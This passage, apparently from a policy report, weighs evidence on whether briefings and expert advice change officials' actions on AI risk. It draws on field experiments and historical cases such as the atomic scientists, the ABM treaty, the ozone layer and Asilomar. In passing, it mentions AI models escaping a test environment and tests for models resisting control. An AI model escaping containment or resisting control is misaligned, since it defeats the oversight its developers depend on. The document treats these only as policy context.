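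Agreements of this kind are weakest where the parties have to interpret them. Legislators who back a testing law for different reasons will want different tests, such as one for hacking ability or one for signs that a model resists control. The parties will also disagree about when to end a measure. The 2025 statement called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Once those conditions were met, a signatory worried only about control would have reason to lift the ban, but one who signed because they believe no machine should surpass human beings would want to keep it.

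## Do officials act on the evidence they are given?

Campaigners usually judge a briefing by what the official did next, but they can't see what the official would have done without it. Experiments avoid this problem by giving information to officials chosen at random and comparing them with officials who didn't receive it. Researchers have done this with state legislators, mayors, congressional offices and people who work on foreign aid. Most of these studies cover only one or two of the six steps from hearing advice to keeping to it, and the study closest to this report's subject, on AI policy, covers only the first.

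### Getting a hearing

The experiment in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) took place in late 2021. The researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices got neutral facts about AI, some got a story, and a control group got only background on the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Each email also stressed either technological competition or ethics. The researchers then counted which offices clicked on the links, signed up for a webinar, or attended it.

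Facts raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to favour either. Green-Lowe's advice to bring vivid anecdotes therefore looks sound, but so does sending a fact sheet. Emphasising ethics worked as well as emphasising competition, and *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that this was true in both parties. Legislatures with plenty of staff responded most, which is a problem for advocates because the legislators who most lack information are also harder to reach.

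A click is weak evidence of how an official will vote. The person clicking may have been a curious assistant, and even after a one-third increase, the number of clicks can still be very small. Schiff and Schiff did not measure what anyone believed afterwards. They also ran the test a year before ChatGPT came out and did not include extinction among their themes.

Political donations can help a group get meetings with senior officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) describes an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All of the members had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices, chosen at random. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew that donors were coming. The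 experiment didn't measure what happened after the meetings, so it doesn't show that donors changed anyone's mind. It does suggest that a safety group with no donors to bring would find it harder to meet senior officials.

Advocates can also gain access to officials by offering help. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomized trial of a program that connects congressional offices with researchers who study issues the offices are already working on, such as the opioid crisis. Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024) reports that legislators who got this help introduced 23% more bills that referred to research. Their staff also reported valuing research more.

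Segerie's private advice in Paris starts in a similar way. The method begins with issues that officials already prioritize, so it avoids the third step, getting an official to make an issue a priority. Someone who wants to talk about superintelligence eventually has to change the subject, and the trial doesn't show what happens then. The researchers in the trial also kept their opinions to themselves. *Helping Congress get the most from research* (2021) stresses that they supplied evidence on specific legislation and did not lobby. A bill that cites research may still be a bad bill, or never pass.

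### What officials believe afterwards

Officials seem to want evidence, and it changes their estimates. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil. In the first, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. Each had some lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could trade them for the findings of a real study. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36.

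Officials who saw a result moved their estimate about a third of the way towards it. For example, someone who expected a gain of 10 points and then read that the study found 4 would end up at about 8. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimate at all. Hjort and colleagues measured these changes within minutes, so some may not have lasted, and some officials may have changed their estimate because they felt they ought to.

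How far a careful reader should move depends on how certain she was beforehand and how precise the study is. In the standard model, named after Thomas Bayes, she moves a fraction k of the way from her old estimate to the new result:

k = v₀² / (v₀² + v₁²)

Here v₀ measures her own uncertainty and v₁ is the study's margin of error. If v₀ is 2 percentage points and v₁ is 1, k is 4/5, so she should move most of the way. If v₁ is 4 instead, k is 4/20, so she should move only a fifth of the way.

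*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) compared real people with this model. The 400 participants came mostly from World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. Only 21% were government officials, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants first estimated the likelihood of various effects of an education programme. They then saw invented results that were better or worse than they expected, with a wide margin of error, a narrow one or none, and gave new estimates.

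The officials changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad, and they paid too little attention to the margins of error. These two biases could lead them to expect almost 10% more from a programme than someone who followed the model. They were also overconfident, giving a range for the likely effect that was 31% too narrow. Researchers had much the same biases, but the officials started out more confident despite knowing less about the programmes.

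The bias towards good news is uncertain, because Hjort and colleagues looked for it among the Brazilian officials and didn't find it. If it is real, it could make warnings about AI less persuasive, though "good news" in the experiment meant only that a programme worked better than expected. Officials' neglect of margins of error may matter more. Estimates of the risk from AI are personal judgements, but an official may treat Greenblatt's 45% or Yampolskiy's 99.999% as a measurement, and may do the same with a company's forecast of economic growth. Vivalt and Coville's participants judged precision better when they were told the size of a study's sample, but a forecast about superintelligence has no sample.

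Most advocates offer officials a conversation, and the effect of giving someone a study result is weak evidence of what a conversation would do. The best-known research on conversations is about deep canvassing, where a canvasser has a long, personal talk with a voter on the doorstep. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites Broockman and Kalla's finding that ten minutes of this changes attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of public opinion past about 3% of the population. Segerie expects little from single meetings partly because of this figure. An earlier study by the same researchers, on Miami voters' attitudes to transgender people, found a larger effect, so 0.08 is not an upper limit. Officials may also be easier to persuade than voters, because voters tend to have settled views on the subjects canvassers raise,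 while many officials have never thought about superintelligence.

Advocates also worry that the danger feels remote. *The As-If Machine* (2026), from the University of Michigan, tested a remedy on the public. Some participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives under a future policy, while others read an expert's account of the same topic. Writing the story made the risk feel closer by nearly the same amount in both experiments, 0.36 standard deviations for cuts to science funding and 0.38 for attacks on satellites. But views on policy shifted by only 0.16 for science funding, compared with 0.54 for satellites. Making a danger feel close evidently doesn't have a fixed effect on what people want done about it.

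### Who brings the information

Whether officials act on the facts they are given can depend on who presents them. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two US state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In one experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed legislators in their offices about bills on veterans' affairs. A member of the legislature's staff gave the same briefings to other legislators, chosen at random.

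The staffer's briefings raised the share of legislators who co-sponsored a bill by about four percentage points. The campaigner's briefings had no detectable effect, even though he had good relationships in the legislature and met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list. In the other three experiments, a college's lobbyist and the head of a trade association sent information about education funding and asked legislators to tweet their support. The information didn't increase the number who tweeted, and in the last experiment nobody did.

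The veterans' experiment included so few legislators that it could have missed a small effect from the campaigner. Some legislators may also have ignored the emails in the other three experiments. Still, Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists and that neutral staff probably have more credibility. They also cite an experiment by other researchers in which lobbying congressional or legislative aides worked over dinner but not in the capitol building, which is consistent with Green-Lowe's argument.

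ControlAI's signatures don't contradict this finding. Legislators could co-sponsor the veterans' bills without a visit, but hardly any MP would have signed ControlAI's statement without being asked. The finding may help explain why Burnham quoted a letter from his own government's AI Security Institute when he warned of a tipping point.

The sender's ideology matters as well as its neutrality. *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, by García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, reports an experiment in which a university and think tanks and newspapers of opposing ideologies sent the same advice to local politicians across Spain. The advice was that certain changes to a town's Wikipedia page could increase tourist spending there. According to the la Caixa Foundation, the whole experiment covered 5,678 municipalities. Adoption rose by 65% when the sender shared the politicians'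 ideology, while advice from the opposite side had no such effect. If politicians reject even such uncontroversial advice because of who sent it, a safety group that becomes identified with one American party should expect the other to be even less receptive.

Officials may also give a familiar expert more weight than a careful study would justify. *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline* (Vivalt, 2025) summarizes an experiment in which 156 policy professionals chose between hypothetical programmes. On average, they would accept an estimated benefit about three percentage points lower if a local expert recommended the programme. Among government officials alone, the figure was about five points, though that estimate is rough. Evidence from the official's own country counted for even more. This gives some support to Segerie's view that sceptical officials need to hear about AI from people independent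 of American companies.

### From belief to policy

Hjort and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to tracking advice from the point where officials hear it to the point where they act on it. At a convention for newly elected Brazilian mayors, they invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session and did not invite another 937. The session explained that towns collect more tax when they send residents a letter that gives the deadline, mentions fines and audits, and says that most people pay on time. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended.

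Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns. Attending the session had raised the chance that a town was sending reminders by about 10 percentage points, from 32%. Because most invited mayors didn't attend, an invitation raised the chance by only about four points. The estimated effect of attending has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points.

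The result is still encouraging for advocates of persuasion. Attending made mayors' and their tax staff's estimates of the letters' benefits more accurate, and the difference was still there more than a year later. Mayors who couldn't stand for re-election seemed about as willing to adopt the letters as those who could, so electoral pressure probably doesn't explain the result, though the groups were too small to be sure.

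But several of the six steps were easy for the mayors. They already wanted more tax revenue, so nobody had to persuade them to make it a priority, and they had the authority to send letters without asking a parliament. Hjort and colleagues point out that they chose a cheap, simple policy with no obvious political risk. They also can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked just as well.

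American cities had evidence that was even easier to act on, and they often didn't use it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to official letters and messages. The cities had agreed to the trials and had results from their own residents, but they went on to use the new wording in only 27% of cases.

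Failed trials can't be the main reason for the low adoption rate. Collins reports in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 30% of the messages that had clearly worked and 25% of those that seemed to make things worse. They adopted more of the messages with large effects, 38% in the top third against 17% in the bottom third, but that difference could be due to chance.

The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had changed a letter the city already sent instead of introducing a new one. Cost doesn't seem to be the reason, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They attribute it to organizational inertia, since a change to an existing letter stays in place when the city sends the letter again the next year. Experts and practitioners had expected cities to follow the evidence much more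 than they did.

This matters for the fifth step, adopting a measure in substance, and it favours modest requests. CeSIA's additional questions for the Hiroshima reporting scheme build on a process that already exists. A licensing authority for frontier AI would need new staff, new procedures and a new law, so inertia would work against it even if nobody opposed it.

Changing someone's mind may not be the best way to change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two large experiments in which AI models tried to persuade a total of 14,779 members of the public. The models got people to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but their effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behaviour. Supplying information helped to change attitudes, but there was no sign that it helped to change behaviour. Officials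 may be different, since acting on information is part of their job, but advocates should still be careful about assuming that a persuaded official will act.

Most policies stay as they are even when well-organized groups want to change them. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed a random sample of 98 issues that people were lobbying on in Washington. Policy had not changed on roughly 60% of them after four years. The side with more money did not reliably win, but defenders of the existing policy had an advantage because they only had to prevent action. When policy did change, the change was usually substantial. A campaign can therefore look like a failure for years and then succeed, but that may be too slow for people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

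In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue instead that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying the research, drafting and political advice that a busy office can't produce for itself. This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies. It also suggests that a safety group might achieve more by drafting a bill for one convinced legislator, as ControlAI did for Sobel, than by winning over ten indifferent ones.

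State legislators who work on AI seem to need this kind of help. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private group chat, "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democratic lawmakers from across the country share and adapt bill wording and exchange information about industry lobbying. These legislators have already passed the first three steps. An adviser who gives them a well-drafted clause may help with the fifth step without changing anyone's beliefs.

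### How far the findings apply to AI

The officials in these experiments faced easier decisions than whether to limit AI. Sending out tax reminders brings a mayor revenue and annoys a few late payers, whereas a legislator who votes to halt the training of larger models opposes some of the richest companies in the world. The AI super PACs have shown that they will spend millions against such politicians. If US cities reused only about three in ten of the messages that had clearly worked, a restriction with organized opponents will probably do worse.

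The evidence for a treaty on superintelligence also differs in kind from the evidence the mayors had. Several randomized trials had shown that tax letters work, and the mayors could check the benefit in their own accounts. Nobody can run a trial of such a treaty, and the case for it rests on forecasts that experts dispute. The officials in Vivalt's experiment preferred results from their own country, but no country has any experience of superintelligence. Advocates can point to smaller events, such as OpenAI's models escaping a test environment, and officials may find those easier to weigh than a forecast. But officials still have to judge how relevant such an escape is to the risk of human extinction.

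Some differences favour the advocates. The tax letters offered mayors about 12% more revenue, but an official who believes even part of a warning about superintelligence has a much stronger reason to act, because it concerns the lives of everyone she knows. Campaigns also return to the same officials many times, whereas most of the experiments tested a single session or a few emails. Repetition may increase their influence, though Camp and colleagues' college lobbyist approached largely the same legislature two years in a row and had no detectable effect in either year.

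Averages can also miss the people who matter most to a campaign. Suppose a briefing leaves 99 legislators unmoved but turns one into a champion who spends years on the issue. An experiment that counts co-sponsors would probably find no effect, even though the campaign might have gained its most valuable supporter. The chance of finding such a champion is a good reason to brief many legislators if the aim is to get a bill introduced or a debate held. One champion helps less when the bill comes to a vote, because the other 99 still have to decide whether to support it.

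The findings apply best to requests that resemble the measures tested, such as an extra question on a reporting form or a longer list of incidents that companies must report. A clear briefing from a trusted source might raise such a request's chance of adoption by several percentage points. An advocate would still do well to attach the request to an existing procedure and find someone inside the government to push for it.

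The experiments provide almost no evidence about the sixth step, keeping to a measure when it becomes burdensome. Hjort and colleagues waited up to two years before they phoned the Brazilian towns, but the letters still cost little to send, and no rival town gained anything by stopping.

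## When scientists have moved governments before

We need to look at longer periods of history to find out whether governments keep to advice that is harder to follow than advice about a tax letter. In the twentieth century, physicists, chemists and biologists all asked for restraint on dangerous technologies when someone powerful stood to lose. One request led to a treaty that every country has now joined, while another got its author suspected of being a spy.

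### When officials turn to experts

Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities is the usual starting point. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, Haas (1992) defines them as groups of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. His argument starts with officials who face a problem so technical that they don't know what their own interests are. A minister who has never heard of the ozone layer can't want to protect it until someone explains what it does, so the experts who explain it help decide what the state wants.

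Officials often ask for this help only after a crisis has shown that their habits no longer work. Some scholars think officials then defer to anyone who can give credible technical advice. Others think officials accept only advice that serves goals they already had or helps them build a coalition. Haas allows for both, but the difference matters to a safety group. If the second view is right, experts can show a government a better way to reach its goals but can't persuade it to give them up.

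Haas also acknowledges that when experts split into factions, politicians tend to settle the matter on political grounds, and that earlier studies found scientists' influence on American policy to be slight and brief.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, collected the conditions under which later researchers had found experts persuasive. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reduced them to five:

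1. The issue is uncertain and politically salient.
2. The experts can reach decision-makers and anticipate what other players will do.
3. The evidence is quantitative, the problem is at least partly technical, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts get involved early, while the terms of the debate are still open, or at a technical stage.
5. They are credible, and more united than their opponents.

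Belfield thought that AI researchers and campaigners largely met these conditions in 2020. This group was wider than the safety community, and one of its main achievements was getting autonomous weapons onto the agenda of a United Nations forum, though it did not get them banned. He correctly expected the group's opportunities for influence to shrink, but not disappear, as AI became more familiar and more political. Since then, AI has become an election issue and the quarrel over Anthropic has weakened the safety community's claim to be united, but the community has gained more access to senior officials.

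Four of the five conditions describe the advisers, their timing or the kind of problem. The third touches on what institutions would have to give up to follow the advice, but none of the five directly addresses how much that would cost them. Cross does expect persuasion to be harder when a change of policy is expensive. She also reports an objection by James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop, who think experts can succeed only as part of a political coalition and so end up bargaining like everyone else.

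### The atomic scientists

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped to draft. In it, Einstein warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and hinted that Germany was already interested. He asked Roosevelt to secure a supply of uranium, speed up research and keep in touch with the physicists. An economist who knew Roosevelt delivered the letter in October, and the president set up a committee.

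The committee began with $6,000 for experiments and moved slowly. A British report of 1941, which concluded that a bomb was practical, probably did more to bring about the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it. But the letter had succeeded in getting the government interested. Szilard's fear of a German bomb led him to help create an American one, which shows how a warning can start the thing it warns about. Landau-Taylor says the warnings about AI did the same.

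In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked for something much harder. He expected other countries to learn how to build the bomb within a few years, so he wanted Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to tell the Soviet Union about the project before using the weapon, in the hope that early openness would lead to joint control. He made his case to both leaders in person. His meeting with Churchill in May went badly, but Roosevelt seemed sympathetic when they met in August. Three weeks later the two leaders agreed in writing to keep the bomb secret and to have Bohr watched in case he leaked information to the Russians.

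In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, urged the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning, and proposed demonstrating it in an uninhabited place in front of observers from many countries. They argued that a surprise attack would set off an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons. Officials were already planning to use the bomb, and they asked a panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, whether a demonstration could end the war. The panel could not suggest one that was likely to do so. As Haas would expect, a government that gets conflicting advice from equally eminent scientists can choose the advice that suits its plans.

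The scientists did better after the war, when they changed their methods. A bill backed by the War Department would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Hundreds of scientists organised against it. They lobbied Congress, spoke to newspapers and civic groups, and won the support of Senator Brien McMahon, who introduced a rival bill. In August 1946 President Harry Truman signed McMahon's Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge. The scientists had arguments and expertise to offer, but they had also learned to campaign publicly, and Hiroshima had made them famous.

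The commission lasted until 1975, and civilian agencies still run the American nuclear programme. But civilian control did not restrain weapons development. In 1949, soon after the first Soviet test, the commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled them within months.

A plan for international control of atomic energy failed in the same year that civilian control succeeded. The plan, shaped largely by Oppenheimer, would have given an international agency ownership of uranium mines and dangerous plants. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations in June 1946, added penalties that no country could veto. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted them destroyed first. The Security Council never approved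 the plan.

Historians disagree about whether a better or earlier argument could have succeeded. Martin Sherwin's *A World Destroyed* (1975) treats the rejection of Bohr's advice as a real choice, made by leaders who hoped the bomb would give them an advantage over Moscow after the war. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which draws on Soviet sources, gives little reason to think Stalin would have given up a bomb of his own. These views are compatible, since Roosevelt could have followed Bohr's advice and it could still have failed because Bohr had no way to persuade Stalin.

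### Teaching Moscow about missile defence

Stalin's successors did accept limits on defences against nuclear missiles, and American experts may have taught them the argument for doing so, which was that such defences can make war more likely. Suppose each superpower has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. The surviving 100 could still devastate the attacker, so neither attacks. If one side then builds a defence that can stop 100 missiles, it might hope to strike first and survive the retaliation. The other side will build more missiles to restore the balance, and in a crisis it will be tempted to fire its missiles before it loses them.

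Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traces how this reasoning became policy. It was developed by American physicists, economists and strategists, many of whom had advised presidents or worked for RAND. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, had helped run a government study in the 1950s on protecting the population, which convinced him that an enormous number of people would die in a major nuclear war however much the country spent on defence. Adler describes the group as several factions with some common ground rather than a united school. Some of its scientists preferred disarmament but backed arms control as a temporary measure. A group can evidently meet Belfield's condition of unity while being only loosely united.

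The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, took up the case and put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) calls this the first time the United States told Soviet leaders that defences, as well as offensive weapons, needed limits. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, the American record of the talks compiled by Read, shows that the discussion went badly. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons caused the tension in the world. He was shocked that McNamara had said in a speech that such weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, which he thought was a commercial way to see the matter. McNamara explained that he wanted limits on both. President Lyndon Johnson repeatedly asked when and where experts from the two sides could meet, but Kosygin would not name a date while the Vietnam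 War continued.

McNamara may have hoped, like some negotiators before him, that the logic would be enough. Adler cites the strategist Johan Holst's remark that Western negotiators in earlier arms talks often expected to convince the Easterners "by logical argument".

The conversation continued at a lower level that December, when American and Soviet scientists spent three days discussing arms control in Moscow at a meeting held under Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from both blocs could meet. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' confidential record, *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, lists an engineer named Alexander Shchukin among the active Soviet participants. Shchukin later joined the Soviet delegation that negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The arguments had therefore reached someone who would soon be able to use them, though nobody can show that the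 meeting changed his mind.

The two governments signed the treaty in May 1972, along with an interim agreement on offensive missiles, so Kosygin got the combination he had asked for. The treaty banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two small sites, which they later reduced to one. Each country could check the other's compliance by satellite, because the defences needed huge radars that took years to build.

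Adler argues that American experts' ideas made the treaty possible, and he offers this as an alternative to balance-of-power explanations. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) also gives much of the credit to contacts between scientists. But both governments had other reasons to sign, since each was giving up an expensive system that might not have worked. The Soviet Union also had cause to fear that American engineers would build a better defence than the one around Moscow. President Richard Nixon wanted his missile defence programme, Safeguard, mainly as something to trade away, and the Senate had nearly blocked it in 1969.

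The experts also had help from people who did not share their theory. The army had planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near Boston, Chicago and other cities, but residents objected and Nixon moved the sites away. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) looks back on his research into several American protest movements of the Cold War. He found that protest could force a government to pursue arms control, and that campaigners could help a president get a treaty through the Senate, but that they had little influence on the terms. Anger about data centres might likewise push a government to negotiate, but it probably won't determine what the agreement says.

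The treaty lasted 30 years, until President George W. Bush took the United States out of it in 2002. He argued that the country now needed protection from smaller states with a few missiles. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and most of the officials who had learned the original argument had left office.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up to the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom would turn ozone into ordinary oxygen many thousands of times, because the reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer. Rowland called for an end to CFCs in spray cans.

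Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but the American public took the prediction seriously, and sales of spray cans fell. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. CFCs were easy to replace in sprays, because manufacturers could use other propellants or sell a pump or a stick instead. The use of CFCs in refrigeration and for cleaning electronics continued to grow, and most of Western Europe did little.

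DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, disputed the science for years. It had promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous. It also looked for substitutes but cut back the search around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely after Ronald Reagan's election.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third each spring. No model had predicted such a hole in the ozone layer. The following year DuPont said it could have substitutes for CFCs ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and American industry endorsed international limits. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established what caused the hole when the protocol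 was signed. The results of the research flights that settled the question came out two weeks later.

Governments then strengthened the protocol. In 1988 a large scientific review found that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. The protocol also barred members from trading in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, so staying out meant losing customers and suppliers. Every country has now joined. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that someone was making one of the banned gases again and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards.

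Scholars have argued over what decided the outcome for almost as long as the protocol has existed. Haas gives a leading role to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who framed the problem and identified policies. Karen Litfin replied in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that most of the scientists avoided recommending any policy. In her account, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency did the persuading by choosing how to present the science, and the ozone hole made their cautious reading of it convincing. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) emphasises national interest. By the American government's own estimates, cutting CFCs would cost so little and prevent so many cancers that it would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had joined.

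DuPont's interests also changed. CFCs brought in only a small part of its revenue, and it expected to lead the market for newer chemicals that a worldwide limit would create. American producers also feared that their government would restrict them but not their European competitors, as it had with spray cans.

Britain's case helps test these explanations. The British Antarctic Survey discovered the ozone hole, so British ministers almost certainly knew about it, yet their government resisted deep cuts until the Montreal Protocol. The chemical company ICI, a major CFC producer, did not want the cuts. Britain changed its position in 1988, after more evidence had come in and ICI was also developing substitutes. Argument clearly mattered, since without the chemists nobody would have had a reason to limit a gas that seemed harmless. But the same facts led to different policies in countries whose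 producers wanted different things.

### Biologists who restrained themselves

The scientists who advised caution about recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together from different organisms, were also the people their advice would restrain. In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain kinds of experiment until they understood the risks, and as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

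About 150 people, most of them biologists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Although several wanted no rules at all, the group agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that became stricter as the estimated danger rose. They would do riskier experiments in sealed laboratories, use bacteria too weak to survive outside, and not do a few kinds of experiment at all. Accounts of the meeting partly credit the agreement to a well-timed session in which lawyers put pressure on the scientists by explaining that they could be sued if an experiment harmed someone.

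The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these principles in June 1976. Laboratories that broke them could lose their grants, but private companies had no legal duty to follow them. As researchers gained experience and nobody fell ill, the institutes relaxed the guidelines, exempting most experiments by the early 1980s. A revised version is still in force.

Supporters see this as a model of responsible science because the researchers stopped before anyone was hurt, matched the rules to the risk and loosened them as the evidence came in. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* (1994) is more critical, arguing that the biologists defined the danger narrowly, as laboratory accidents, to keep control of the rules. The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. When Congress considered binding laws in 1977, many of the same scientists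 lobbied against them, and none passed. Cross reports that some critics suspect experts in general of this kind of self-interest.

Both accounts can be true. Asilomar worked quickly because it required little, a delay of about seven months and then some better equipment. It also worked because the people who had to comply were few, knew each other and mostly depended on the same funders. AI researchers held their own conference at Asilomar in 2017, and Belfield notes that several thousand signed the resulting principles. But by then a large part of their field worked for competing companies, and no grant-maker had control over them.

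The biologists' restraint didn't extend to people with other aims. In the same years, the Soviet Union was using genetic engineering in a secret biological weapons programme, even though it had joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons. The convention didn't provide for inspections.

### Climate change

Expert agreement and official acceptance have not been enough to make governments deal with climate change. President Johnson's science advisers described the danger from carbon dioxide in 1965. Since 1988 governments have had a permanent panel to assess the research, and they approve its summaries line by line. Nearly all of them signed a convention in 1992 that accepted the need to prevent dangerous warming. Yet annual emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

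*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, documents how fossil fuel companies worked to create doubt about climate science, so some of the delay in cutting emissions was a failure of persuasion. But governments that accepted the science also moved slowly. Economies ran almost entirely on fossil fuels, the alternatives were expensive, and each country would bear the full cost of its own cuts while sharing the benefit with everyone. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that harmed the American economy or bound rich countries alone. The United States has since joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice, most recently in January 2026.

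Emissions have fallen in some rich countries, and solar panels and batteries are now cheap enough that many people buy them without caring about the climate. Governments subsidized these technologies early on, partly because scientists had persuaded them to, and the subsidies helped bring prices down. The scientists' advice therefore had some effect, but it took decades, and much of the effect came from making clean technology cheaper.

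### What the cases have in common

The table leaves out the 1939 letter, which asked for a weapon and not for restraint.

| | International control of atomic energy | Missile defence | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Broad on the arms race, split on using the bomb | Several factions with common ground | Strong by 1987, but not on what caused the hole | Strong on caution, weak on the size of the risk | Very strong |
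| Cost to those restrained | A decisive weapon | An expensive, unproven system | Modest for the main producers | Delay and safer laboratories | Very high |
| Substitutes | None | Deterrence by offensive missiles | In sight by 1986 | Weakened bacteria | Expensive until the 2010s |
| Verification | Inspectors inside the Soviet Union | Satellites | Trade records and air samples | Funders and local committees | Fairly good for fossil fuels |
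| Rival states | United States and Soviet Union | The same two, nearly equal in strength | Commercial rivals | None in open research | Commercial and strategic rivals |
| Triggering event | Hiroshima | No single event | Antarctic hole, 1985 | Berg's planned experiment | No single event |
| Result | Rejected, 1946 | Treaty, 1972 to 2002 | Binding and later strengthened | Guidelines, later relaxed | Accepted widely, acted on slowly |

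The results in the bottom row track cost more closely than they track expert agreement. Climate scientists agree at least as firmly as the ozone scientists did but have achieved less. The biologists disagreed about how dangerous their work was, yet got their rules within two years. This fits the view that leaders take advice that serves their existing goals. Roosevelt wanted to win the war, so he welcomed Einstein's letter but not Bohr's request.

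But several of the successful advisers or their allies found ways to make their advice easier to follow. The threat of regulation led DuPont to resume its search for substitutes for CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol's trade rules made it expensive for countries to stay out. The American and Soviet governments limited missile defences before either had built a large system, when they had less to give up and fewer jobs depended on the work. Governments also accepted a 50% cut in CFCs before they accepted a ban.

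The missile defence treaty shows that rivals who distrust each other can agree on a limit when each can see what the other is doing. The Soviet weapons programme shows that a limit can fail when they can't. A triggering event seems to help mostly when a plan is ready. Governments had been negotiating about ozone for years when the hole appeared, whereas Hiroshima came before anyone had worked out how international control would work.

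A worldwide halt to superintelligence shares some of the worst features of these cases. It would cost developers a great deal, as climate policy costs oil companies, and it would require rival powers to trust or watch each other, as international control of atomic energy did. Narrower AI systems could provide many of the benefits, but they would not fully satisfy people who want superintelligence itself. However, nobody has built superintelligence yet, so a ban would not take away anything already in use. Whether countries could verify a halt depends on how easily they can monitor large data centres and the chips inside them. Testing rules and incident reports are closer to the biologists' guidelines, since they are cheap and researchers already know how to do much of the work. As with those guidelines, the people who write them may be able to keep the hardest questions off the agenda.

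### What so few cases can't settle

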